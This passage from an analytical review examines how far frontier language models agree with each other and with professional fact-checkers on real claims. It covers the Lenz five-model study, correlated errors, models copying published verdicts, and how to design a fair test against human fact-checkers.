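To find the lowest confidence score, a user has to ask all five models, and can then see whether they agree. But most of the low scores came from Fable 5, which scored its confidence at 8 or lower on 495 of the 546 claims where at least one model did. The published counts imply that verdicts were two or more steps apart on at most 13% of claims when Fable 5 gave a 9 or 10, and on at least a third when it gave a lower score. Fable 5's confidence alone would therefore have been a useful warning of disagreement, whereas Gemini's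 could have flagged only 4% of claims.

The verdict label already provides some of that warning. The models gave a 9 or 10 to 92% of their True verdicts and 84% of their False verdicts, but to only about half of the verdicts in between.

### Why the May and July figures don't show a trend

Jordanov (2026) had published an earlier version under the same title in May, with more disagreement on every measure.

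| | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | True, Mostly True, Misleading, False | True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False, False |
| Definitions in the prompt | No | Yes |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | No | Yes |
| Models with web search | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Any disagreement | 67% | 63% |
| Two or more steps apart | 34% | 23% |
| True against False | 21% | 3% |
| Ordinal α | 0.64 | 0.77 |

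The new claims, new models or new prompt in the July study could each have caused the fall from 21% to 3%, so it isn't good evidence that models came to agree much more in two months. The extra label, Mostly False, also changed what counted as True against False. In May, a model that thought a claim was largely wrong but had some basis in fact had to choose between Misleading and False. In July it could choose Mostly False, which no longer counted as False against another model's True. Jordanov and colleagues say that the two sets of numbers can't be compared.

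Search probably made a difference too. Three of the May models had to rely on memory to judge claims about events after their training. The May panel also included Gemini 3 Pro with and without search, and the two versions gave different verdicts on 25% of claims. To measure a trend, researchers would need to give the July claims and prompt to the older models or to future ones.

### Objections to the study

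Each model judged each claim only once, so the differences between models include each model's own run-to-run variation. If two runs of the same model differed on a hypothetical 10% of these claims, that would account for about 10 of the 37 percentage points of disagreement between an average pair of models. At 25%, it would account for most of the disagreement. Jordanov and colleagues acknowledge that a rerun would probably shift the numbers. They requested a temperature of zero where the software allowed it, but they would have needed to run each model a second time to measure the remaining variation.

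The models also had no label for claims they couldn't judge. The five models used all five labels for the claim that no lossless copy of an obscure album exists. Some of them were probably guessing, whereas an outlet like Snopes could have chosen Unproven. Jordanov and colleagues reply that some models declined to judge far more readily than others in early tests, and that a refusal can't be compared with a wrong verdict and gives the user nothing. They included the confidence score so that models could express doubt. Forced guesses are unlikely to explain all the disagreement, because even among claims on which every model's confidence was above 6, 18% had verdicts two or more steps apart.

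Lenz's platform rewrote the claims in neutral language before giving them to the models. Jordanov gives the example of a user who wrote that Canadian authorities were "throwing Christians in jail for quoting the Bible!!!" The models would instead judge whether, by April 4, 2026, the authorities had jailed people for publicly quoting the Bible "because of their Christian beliefs". The July paper points out that all five models received identical text, so wording can't explain why they differed. That is a good defence of the comparison, but the percentages apply to the rewritten claims. People who consult different chatbots will usually word their questions differently, which could add to the disagreement.

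Jordanov is the chief executive of Lenz, which offers fact-checking and benefits if people distrust a single chatbot's verdict. But the researchers left Lenz's own verdicts out of the comparison and published their code and every model's answers, so anyone can recalculate the results. The commercial interest is more of a concern in the choice of headline figure, since 63%, 23% and 3% all describe the same data fairly.

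The most persistent criticism is that some of the disagreement the study measures is about what "mostly" means. In *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, a Hacker News discussion of the May version, the programmer Simon Willison objected that the prompt didn't define its labels. He cited the claim that all almonds are grown in California, which four models called False and one called Misleading. Jordanov replied that ordinal α gives small disagreements less weight, and pointed to the 21% of claims that received both a True and a False verdict. He also agreed that the share of claims with larger disagreements might make a better headline. The July version added definitions but kept the broader figure in its headline.

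One-line definitions may not be enough to produce high agreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students sort political texts by written rules. When they rewrote the rules for one task with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the students (α) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, although two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions. More detailed rules would probably raise agreement among the Lenz models too.

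Rules for labels can't fix an ambiguous claim, however. The Lenz models' verdicts on "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world" were two False, two Mostly True and one True. The answer could depend on whether "illegal" means that no country recognises ownership of people or that every country punishes it. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed most on texts that people also disagreed about. In the tasks where people agreed most, the chance that two randomly drawn model answers differed was about 8% when all three people agreed and 25% when they didn't.

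Both versions of the Lenz study note that people also disagree about such labels, citing the κ of 0.619 from AVeriTeC. That is a free-marginal κ, so it isn't comparable with an ordinal α of 0.77. The free-marginal κ for the July models would be about 0.54.

### Other comparisons of models

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests that users of the social network X sent to the Grok and Perplexity bots between February and September 2025. On posts that both bots rated, the two agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other false.

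Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar also matched on 53% of claims in the July study. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the models, labels and material were different. Posts that people ask both bots about may also be unusually contentious. Still, the X data show that substantial disagreement isn't limited to Lenz's users or prompt.

Models with similar test scores can get different questions right. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level science test GPQA. Among models that scored above 60%, pairs gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and between 17% and 32% of the GPQA questions.

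These differences can affect research that relies on model labels. Yang and Wang had eight models score student essays from a trial of a literacy programme. Every model's scores showed that the programme helped, but the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human scores. A newsroom that used a model to compare the honesty of two politicians could have a similar problem if the model gave harsher verdicts on the kind of claim that one of them tends to make.

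Yang and Wang's figures also show how much models' errors can overlap. Suppose that two models each answer 70% of questions correctly and give different answers to only 16%. Exactly one of them can be right on at most 16% of questions, because their answers differ whenever that happens. Both must therefore be wrong on at least 22%, compared with 9% if their errors were independent.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of truth

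If models made independent errors, a unanimous verdict would be almost conclusive. Five models that each judged 80% of true-or-false claims correctly would all be right on 33% of claims (0.8⁵) and all be wrong on 0.03% (0.2⁵), so a unanimous verdict would be correct 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose that all five models get the same 10% of claims wrong, perhaps because the same false article comes up in every search. On the rest, each model is right 89% of the time and their errors are independent, so each model's overall accuracy is still 80%. All five are right on about 50% of claims and wrong on about 10%, so a unanimous verdict is correct about 83% of the time, only slightly more often than a single model's verdict.

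*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 37 models tended to choose the same wrong answers on MMLU-Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% of the time on another, where 13% was expected by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same developer and for more accurate models.

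*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure, 87%, for legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of its 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, because voting can't identify which model is correct. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

These tests have several wrong options per question. When a verdict can only be True or False, two models that are both wrong about a claim always agree, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same claims.

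Using models from different companies may not make their errors much less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two replies is better, and found that their errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that GPT-4.1 models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, though he describes that comparison as exploratory.

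Shared training text is one likely cause of agreement between models, and web search can add another by leading several models to the same page. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found ten leading chatbots prone to repeating falsehoods, including Russian disinformation. A common source can also make models agree on the right answer. Full Fact asked several chatbots about AI-generated images of Earth before and after publishing a fact-check of them. Two Gemini models were still wrong afterwards. Grok and another Gemini model answered correctly, but both used Full Fact's article, so their answers amount to one piece of evidence.

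*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that consensus among models improves accuracy to the extent that their wrong answers are spread across different options instead of concentrated on one. It also points out that counting votes cannot detect an error when every model gives the same wrong answer, so the share of such questions sets a minimum error rate.

Consensus also worked fairly well when the models were given the evidence. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* used five models to check whether facts in summaries of cancer research matched the original title and abstract. Accepting a fact when four of the five models approved it gave the best agreement with a panel of experts (κ = 0.67), and requiring more models to approve let fewer false facts through. But these models only had to compare two texts, so they would all have accepted an error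 in the abstract itself.

A developer who wants verdicts from several models should therefore choose ones that are accurate and that make different mistakes from one another. Of the combinations that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested, those that mixed leading commercial models with openly downloadable ones provided the most independent information and the most accurate majority votes.

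## How closely models match fact-checkers' verdicts

The Lenz study had no reference verdicts to compare against. Researchers who want them usually give a model claims that an outlet has already fact-checked and count how often the model's verdicts match the published ones. Agreement ranges from little better than chance to almost perfect, and much of that variation comes from the number of labels and whether the model could read the outlet's verdict.

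### Two, three and five labels

Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, tested four Llama 3 models on 17,856 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and January 2024. They left out social media posts because PolitiFact had rated most of them false. Each model received the claim, the speaker and the context, and in half of the tests it also received the top ten web search results. It judged every claim three times, and the researchers scored the majority verdict.

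They did this with three scales. The five-label scale was PolitiFact's own, with Pants on Fire counted as False. The three-label scale joined True to Mostly True and False to Mostly False, and the two-label scale also moved Half True to the true side. These are the results for the best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters:

| Labels | Always giving the commonest label | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Chance-corrected, with search |
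|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.3% | 35.7% | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 47.3% | 55.6% | 58.9% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 52.7% | 70.7% | 73.4% | 0.47 |

The last column applies the formula for κ, on the assumption that the model used each label about as often as PolitiFact did.

The same model is therefore 41% or 73% accurate on the same claims, depending on how many labels the scale has. Fewer labels make guessing easier, but that explains only part of the difference, since the chance-corrected figure nearly doubles too. Many of the model's errors must have been between labels that the coarser scales merge. For example, if PolitiFact rates a claim Half True and the model rates it Mostly True, the model is wrong on the three- and five-label scales but right on the two-label scale.

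Older models showed the same pattern. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly classified more than 90% of the claims PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire when they only had to choose between true and false. Neither model could reliably predict PolitiFact's exact rating.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on about 6,100 claims. The models could choose any of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "Not Enough Information". They were scored by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 score combines how often the model matched PolitiFact when it used the label with how often it used the label when PolitiFact did.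 Standard models without search scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason before answering were not consistently better. Where reasoning helped, the gain averaged 0.06, and one Gemini model did slightly worse with it. All 15 models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

A weighted κ can make results on a fine scale look much better than accuracy does. *FACT5* (Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan, 2025) collected 150 statements that fact-checking outlets had rated between January 2024 and January 2025, 111 of them from PolitiFact. Its program splits each statement into separate claims, searches for evidence on each claim and asks a model for an overall verdict on a five-label scale. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, κ with squared weights was 0.68, compared with 0.43 when the model saw only the statement. But the program's accuracy, averaged over the five labels, was 25%, compared with 20% for picking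 labels at random.

Squared weights penalize near misses only lightly, which accounts for some of that contrast. The κ also leaves out the 49 statements, a third of the total, that the model called Unverifiable, whereas the accuracy figure counts them as misses.

Chowdhury and colleagues also report a κ of 0.81 from three runs per statement, but they kept whichever run came closest to the outlet's rating. That method wouldn't work on a new claim, which has no rating yet. The majority vote that Sahitaj and colleagues used is a fairer way to score repeated runs.

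Even with this advantage, the other model in the test, Mistral 7B, matched the outlets' verdict on only 22% of the statements they had rated Half True. It called 40% of them Mostly True and 33% Mostly False. It did much better on statements rated False, calling 93% of them False or Mostly False. PolitiFact and the Post also disagree most in the middle of the scale, so low scores there are partly due to inconsistency in the human verdicts used to score the models.

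### Claims that misrepresent a study

*Beyond Verdicts* tests models on 84 false health claims, which are harder to judge because each cites a real study that doesn't support it. Expert reviewers at the website Health Feedback had explained what was wrong with each claim. The models rated every claim on a simpler scale (Correct, Incorrect or Not Enough Information) three times under each set of conditions.

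| Model | "Incorrect", no study supplied | "Incorrect", full study, short prompt | "Incorrect", full study, detailed prompt | Same verdict in all three runs, full study, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 32.5% | 74.6% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 19.8% | 44.6% | 100% |

When given the full study and the detailed prompt, Claude was the most consistent model but the least accurate. It accepted about 39% of the false claims as Correct in every run. GPT-5 changed its verdict on more than a quarter of the claims but rejected far more of them than Claude did.

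Replacing the short prompt with detailed fact-checking instructions raised the share of Incorrect verdicts by 25 to 42 percentage points.

Oddly, all three models did better without the study than with it. They may have learned Health Feedback's reviews in training, since the reviews are public. Or seeing a study's text may make a claim that misuses the study seem better supported. The models still rejected most of ten newer claims from 2025 and 2026, but ten are too few to rule out memorisation. The test also contains no true claims, so a program that always answered Incorrect would score 100%. Similarly, a model that called everything False came out ahead in the Swiss migration study.

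A model can reach the same verdict as the reviewers for different reasons. The researchers broke each explanation into lines of reasoning and compared them with the expert review. GPT-5 rejected the claim and shared a line of reasoning with the reviewer on 32% of claims, Qwen on 15% and Claude on 8%. But between 80% and 87% of each model's lines of reasoning either matched the review or were judged to be grounded in the study and to justify the verdict. These judgments are fairly weak evidence, because they relied on the three tested models as judges and on one of the researchers, who knew which model had written each explanation.

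### Chatbots answering the public

*@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, also compares the Grok and Perplexity bots' answers on X with human fact-checkers' ratings. On a sample of 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Both bots' rates were significantly lower than the rate among fact-checkers, but the rates for versions of Grok accessed through the API were not.

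In a later version of the study, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), three hired fact-checkers rated a larger sample of 188 posts. They agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, and Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The gap shrank from about nine percentage points to 1.4. Testing a different version of Grok may explain some of the change, but the human figure also fell by almost five points. A sample of 100 posts is evidently too small to measure either figure precisely.

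Wack and Warren sampled 10% of the fact-checking requests that users sent to Grok in January and February 2026. Of the 24,439 posts for which they had an answer, Grok called 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge the rest. The PolitiFact claims that Sahitaj and colleagues used had a fairly similar mix, with 33% True or Mostly True, 20% Half True and 47% Mostly False or False. A test with far fewer true claims would be a poorer guide to how a chatbot handles such requests, because a model that calls too many claims false could score well on it.

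Chatbots usually answer in prose, so researchers have to turn each reply into a label before counting matches. Two people who labelled 100 of Grok's replies chose the same label for 84%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled the full sample, agreed with each of them on 74%. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a reply gave a mixed verdict or a plain true or false. Some apparent mismatches between a chatbot and a fact-checker could come from the labelling.

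Separately from its daily benchmark, Full Fact has been asking three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims just before it publishes its own fact-checks, and again afterwards. In the first five months it listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Some involved several models. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window was real. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

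The companies objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used the API instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. These are reasonable objections, but Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact-checks were presumably online for Gemini to find.

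NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with six chatbots debunking false stories about three-quarters of the time on average. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. One leading question, for example, was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots, which had web access, answered all 30 questions in July 2026.

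NPR counted a reply as a debunk only if it began with a correct answer or challenged the false premise, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count that reply as a debunk. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" replies gave useful context. The 180 replies cover only 15 stories, all of them false, so the result does not measure how often chatbots wrongly reject true ones.

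In a NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time and seven Chinese ones failed 53% of the time. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. The type of failure matters because a refusal leaves the user uninformed but doesn't endorse the falsehood.

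### The ceiling set by human disagreement

If two outlets give the same verdict on 70% of claims, a model that matches one of them on 70% may be no worse than a third outlet. To match that outlet on 95%, the model would have to reproduce the outlet's habits, including choices that other fact-checkers would have made differently.

A model could match each outlet on more than 70% of claims, even though the outlets match each other on only 70%. Suppose that every claim has a usual verdict, which each outlet gives with probability p, independently of the other. If the outlets never match on any other verdict, they agree with probability p². Setting p² to 0.70 gives a p of about 0.84, so a model that always gave the usual verdict would match each outlet on about 84% of claims. Averaging a crowd's ratings helps for the same reason.

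A score well above 84% would be suspicious in this example. To score that high, the model would have to predict when this outlet departs from the usual verdict, and the easiest way to do that is to read the outlet's article.

The fact-checkers in the larger X sample agreed 59.3% of the time, which by the same calculation puts the best independent score at about 77%. Grok-3 scored 57.9%, close to what another fact-checker would achieve but well below 77%. PolitiFact and the Post gave the same rating to 64% of the claims they both checked, whereas Llama 3.3 matched PolitiFact on 40.5% with the same number of labels. The comparison favours the outlets somewhat, since they can read each other's work and the claims they share may be easier. Even so, a gap of more than 20 points suggests Llama was a worse judge than a second outlet would be.

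A model that matches fact-checkers' verdicts as often as a human does may still be worse, because its mismatches may be more serious. When PolitiFact and the Post disagreed about a claim, one never gave it the top rating while the other gave it one of the bottom two. Chatbots make errors that a professional fact-checker would be very unlikely to publish. Grok at first falsely told Full Fact that Zohran Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected this but wrongly added that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

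When a model and a fact-checker disagree, researchers should report how far apart their verdicts are and have someone read the largest mismatches. A fair way to do this would be to show a fact-checker both verdicts with their reasons, without saying which came from the model, and ask whether each is defensible. Some mismatches will be the model's mistakes, and others will be reasonable differences of opinion. In a few, the outlet's verdict may be out of date. Quelle and Bovet suggest that the correct label for some PolitiFact claims may have changed as more facts emerged.

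### Copying the published verdict

A model with web search can look up the fact-checkers' published verdicts. In tests by DeVerna and colleagues, search raised GPT-4o's macro F1 by 0.50, a far bigger gain than reasoning produced. GPT-4o linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim in 46% of its answers. Google's Gemini models almost never gave links when they had search, and scored lower with it than without it.

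The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and GPT-4o's score reached 0.90. They conclude that models can assign the right label when they have good information. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model only had to recognise the relevant summary and repeat its label. Removing the verdicts from the summaries would have better tested whether the models could judge the evidence.

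Copying raises both agreement and self-consistency. Suppose that a model working alone matches an outlet on 40% of claims, and that two of its runs match on 70%. It then gets web search, finds the outlet's article for 46% of the claims and always copies the rating. If nothing changes for the remaining 54%, the new figures are:

- agreement with the outlet: 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.40 ≈ 68%
- agreement between two runs: 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.70 ≈ 84%

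The model now seems to agree with the outlet about as often as another outlet would, although its own judgment hasn't improved at all.

When a user asks about a rumour that PolitiFact has already investigated, copying PolitiFact's answer is often what they need. But copying inflates the model's score, which misleads people who use it to predict how the model will handle claims that nobody has checked.

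Even with search turned off, models can draw on fact-checks they learned in training. NPR cites research by Morgan Wack and others that found this training may greatly improve models' answers about the same falsehoods.

### How researchers try to prevent copying

The simplest precaution is to block fact-checking sites. Sahitaj and colleagues excluded well-known American ones and any search result containing words such as "PolitiFact", "fact-check" or "debunk". This left 667 claims with no evidence.

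It also let through evidence that became available only after the claim was made. In one of their examples, a June 2017 *New York Times* editorial linked a map from Sarah Palin's political action committee to the shooting of Representative Gabby Giffords. The search results included reports of the newspaper's correction and of Palin's later lawsuit, and Llama cited both when it rated the claim False. Chowdhury and colleagues blocked PolitiFact but admit that its findings could still have reached their model through other websites that repeat them.

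A date limit should catch more of this. *RW-Post* (2026), which tests the checking of posts that combine text and images, excludes major fact-checking sites and anything published on or after the date of the original fact-check. But it can be hard to find out when a page was published. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) looked for dates on 5,565 pieces of evidence in the AVeriTeC dataset and found a trustworthy one for only 40%. Of the dated pieces, 19% were later than the claim. The paper also cites a study in which search engines' date filters returned pages from after the chosen date.

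Lu and Setiawan compared a model's accuracy with and without evidence published after the claim. On AVeriTeC, the model was 84.4% accurate with all the evidence and 78.2% accurate with only the evidence they could date to before the claim. They attribute about half of the difference to hindsight. Restricting evidence by date also left many claims with little or no evidence, which would itself lower accuracy. On a second dataset, QuanTemp++, later evidence made almost no difference, because only 4% of the evidence was published after the claim.

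Their cut-off is stricter than the one for human fact-checkers, who start after the claim appears and can use anything published up to the day their article comes out. The date of the fact-check is the fairer limit for comparing models with people.

Neither kind of filter affects what a model has memorised. To look for memorised answers, Lu and Setiawan tested Qwen3-14B on claims without any evidence, then tested it again with the names replaced by placeholders. The share of true claims it classified correctly fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because most of the claims were false and the model answered False more often without the names. The drop on true claims doesn't prove memorisation by itself, because removing names can make a claim impossible to check, such as a claim that an unnamed country has developed a vaccine. However, an older model that couldn't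 have learned the outcomes didn't show the same drop, which makes memorisation more plausible.

Researchers can also use claims newer than the model. For *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 claims from the last three months of 2025 and asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write a fact-check of each from memory. They then compared the evidence in the models' fact-checks with that in the published articles. Depending on the model and the measure of similarity, the evidence overlapped enough for 17% to 29% of the claims to count as potentially contaminated.

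A model that hasn't seen the verdict on a new rumour can sometimes still refute it with what it already knows, because new rumours often revive old ones or depend on older facts. Human fact-checkers also use prior knowledge this way, and it is harder to object to than copying a verdict. Using prior knowledge still affects the models' scores, by up to 11 points of macro F1, and can change which model ranks first. Even with access to search, every model scored below 56 out of 100 on the claims that none of the six could reconstruct from memory. Those claims may also be harder for people to check.

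Full Fact's method of asking just before publication is the most reliable of these precautions, because the model can't have retrieved or been trained on an article that hasn't been published. Another outlet may already have checked the claim, but researchers can search for earlier fact-checks. Asking again afterwards shows the effect of publication. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly once the fact-check was online, while Grok continued to describe an AI-generated video of a cost of living protest as real. If Full Fact published all the answers, including the correct ones, researchers could use the change in each model's score to estimate how much of its agreement depends on access to the fact-check.

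## Choosing a human baseline and an acceptable level

The comparison of Grok-3 with fact-checkers on posts from X was fair because both agreement figures came from pairs of separate judges who rated the same posts with the same three labels. Other comparisons often set a model's figure against a human figure that measures something else, which can make the same model look very good or very bad.

### Matching the figures

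| What the model figure compares | Human counterpart | Human evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one model on the same claim | One fact-checker rating the same claim twice | No known retest of professionals |
| Different models | Different outlets, or fact-checkers working separately | 64% and 70% for outlets, 63% for the Upwork panel |
| A model and a fact-checker | Two fact-checkers | 59% and 64% on posts from X |
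| Runs on different wordings of a claim | Fact-checkers given different wordings | No known test |

The rate at which two outlets agree is easy to find, but it sets much too low a bar for repeated runs of a model. Two outlets may differ in judge, wording, date and labels, all of which stay the same when a model gets the same prompt twice. In 168 of the 228 mismatches that Lee and colleagues examined between Snopes and PolitiFact, the cause was an extra Snopes label, a slightly different claim or an early check. None of these can make a model contradict itself a minute later. A model that repeats its verdict only 70% of the time, about as often as those two outlets matched, is therefore doing badly.

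Low self-consistency also limits how often a model can agree with anyone else. Suppose that two models independently give label i to a claim with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ. They match with probability Σpᵢqᵢ and, because (pᵢ − qᵢ)² is never negative:

Σpᵢqᵢ ≤ (Σpᵢ² + Σqᵢ²) / 2

The right-hand side is the average of the two models' self-consistency. If each model gives the same verdict on a repeat run 70% of the time, the two can agree on at most 70% of claims, even if they favor the same verdict on every claim.

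Agreement between repeated runs of one model can be much higher than agreement between different models. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts for empathy twice, and the α between the two rounds was 0.99. The α between Llama's labels and a GPT model's was 0.80, which is respectable for two different models but would be alarmingly low for two runs of this Llama model.

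None of this shows that a professional fact-checker would do better than 70%. Until someone retests professionals, there is no good evidence that a model repeats itself "as well as a human".

Each fact-checker's vote helps to form the panel's majority verdict, which inflates their agreement with it. When the Upwork panel had a majority, each member matched it about 85% of the time on average, although two members matched each other on only 63% of articles. A model has no vote, so a fair baseline for it is how often a fact-checker matches the other members.

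### Three similar percentages

*Beyond Benchmarks* reports match rates for the ten possible pairs of the five models in the Lenz study, and these rates average 63%. PolitiFact and the Post reportedly gave the same rating to 49 of Lim's 77 claims, or 64%, and Snopes and PolitiFact matched on 70%. A reader could conclude from these figures that models disagree with one another about as much as fact-checkers do.

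| | Lenz models | PolitiFact and the Post | Snopes and PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical verdicts | 63% | 64% | 70% |
| Claims | 997 from users of a fact-checking platform | 77 by candidates in the 2016 election | 749 rumours and political claims |
| Who chose the claims | Users | Both outlets | Both outlets |
| Wording | Identical | Similar, matched by hand | Similar, matched by a program |
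| Labels | One set of five | Two scales converted to five levels | PolitiFact's scale and a longer Snopes list |

The mix of verdicts differs too. On average, the models called 68% of their claims True or Mostly True, compared with 29% of the articles in Snopes' archive and 11% in PolitiFact's.

Correcting for chance doesn't make the comparison more informative, because neither raw nor chance-corrected agreement adjusts for how hard the claims were. The models and Lim's outlets have similar raw agreement, and chance agreement is about 31% for both, so the corrected figure is about 0.47 for both. Lim's sample is also too small to give a precise rate.

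The models all received the same text, date and labels, so a fairer human baseline should exclude mismatches that arose because the outlets differed in these. For Snopes and PolitiFact, this raises the match rate from 70% to about 87%, after allowing for false matches. Against the higher baseline, the models seem to agree 24 points less often than the outlets, even though all the verdicts are the same as before.

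The models look more consistent after adjusting for the mix of verdicts. On the 148 claims that most of them called False, all five agreed 51% of the time, which puts pairwise agreement between 66% and 80%, or 7 to 21 points below 87%. But choosing claims by the models' own majority favours agreement, so this isn't a clean comparison either.

Some differences between the models and the outlets cannot be adjusted for. Lenz's users ask about matters that few outlets would check, such as the electrical properties of used transformer oil. Outlets can also read each other's articles before reaching a verdict. The models could search the web, but they cited Lenz's own verdict on the claim in only 10 of 5,000 runs. Depending on which adjustments one accepts, the models agree about as often as the outlets do, or much less often.

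How a study handles middle verdicts can change its agreement figure just as much. In *@Grok Is This True?*, the Grok and Perplexity bots agreed on 52.6% of posts. Wack and Warren asked Perplexity to judge posts that Grok had already rated, and Perplexity confirmed 291 of 355 plain true or false verdicts (82%). The two studies used different posts and prompts, but Wack and Warren's figure also leaves out posts that either model called mixed or that Perplexity couldn't resolve, which are the posts where disagreement is most likely.

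### A test that could settle the question

The Lenz researchers hope to have people label their claims and to run each model more than once in future versions. That would supply much of what is missing. A sound test would go roughly like this:

1. Draw claims at random from those that people actually submit, before any outlet has published a verdict on them. Include enough true, false and mixed claims to measure agreement on each kind, then weight the results back to the original mix.
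2. Give people and models the same wording, date and labels. Define the labels and include one for claims that the evidence can't settle.
3. To test judgment alone, give everyone the same saved pages. To test the whole job, let everyone search, with the same cut-off date for evidence.
4. Have at least three fact-checkers rate every claim without consulting one another.
5. Ask some of them to rate a subset again several weeks later, mixed in with new claims so that they are less likely to remember their answers.
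6. Run each model at least five times per claim, with the settings that its users have.
7. Use one agreement statistic for every comparison: fact-checkers with themselves and with one another, runs with runs, models with models, and models with fact-checkers.
8. Decide how far a model may fall short of the human figure and still pass, and write this margin down before seeing any results.

The definitions need a separate trial. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, had all ten annotators label about 50 items for each task. The researchers then answered the annotators' questions and rewrote unclear rules before the main round, in which five people labelled each item separately. A fact-checking test could do the same, as long as the trial claims don't count towards the result.

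The number of claims determines whether the margin means anything. Suppose that a model matches fact-checkers on 66% of 200 claims, while fact-checkers match one another on 70% of 200 different claims. If each claim supplies one comparison, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.047

The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −13 to +5 points. With a margin of 5 points, this result is inconclusive, because the model could be slightly better than the fact-checkers or 13 points worse. Reporting "no significant difference" and treating the two as equal would be a mistake, since a small enough study will rarely find a significant difference even when a real one exists.

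Even if both rates were 70%, the researchers would need about 650 claims in each set to narrow the interval to 5 points either way. Using the same claims for both figures helps, because a hard claim tends to lower both. If the correlation between the two sets of matches were 0.5, the interval from 200 shared claims would be roughly −10 to +2, which is narrower but still too wide to show whether the difference is within a 5-point margin.

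### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this kind of comparison into a pass-or-fail test of whether a model represents a group of human annotators as well as the group's own members do. They recommend at least three annotators and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are fact-checkers. The researchers first leave Ann out and count, for each claim, how many of the other two agreed with her verdict and how many agreed with the model's. If Ann's verdict was Mixed but Ben's, Cara's and the model's were all False, the claim counts for the model. If equally many agreed with Ann and with the model, the claim counts for both.

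Over 100 claims, the model might win 14, Ann might win 15, and 71 might be ties. The model then did at least as well as Ann on 85 claims, and she did at least as well as the model on 86, so her lead is one percentage point. A paired t-test checks whether her lead is reliably below a margin called ε. With an ε of 0.15, the test statistic is:

t = (0.01 − 0.15) / 0.054 ≈ −2.6

This gives a p-value of about 0.006, so the model counts as beating Ann. The researchers repeat the test for Ben and Cara, correcting for running several related tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

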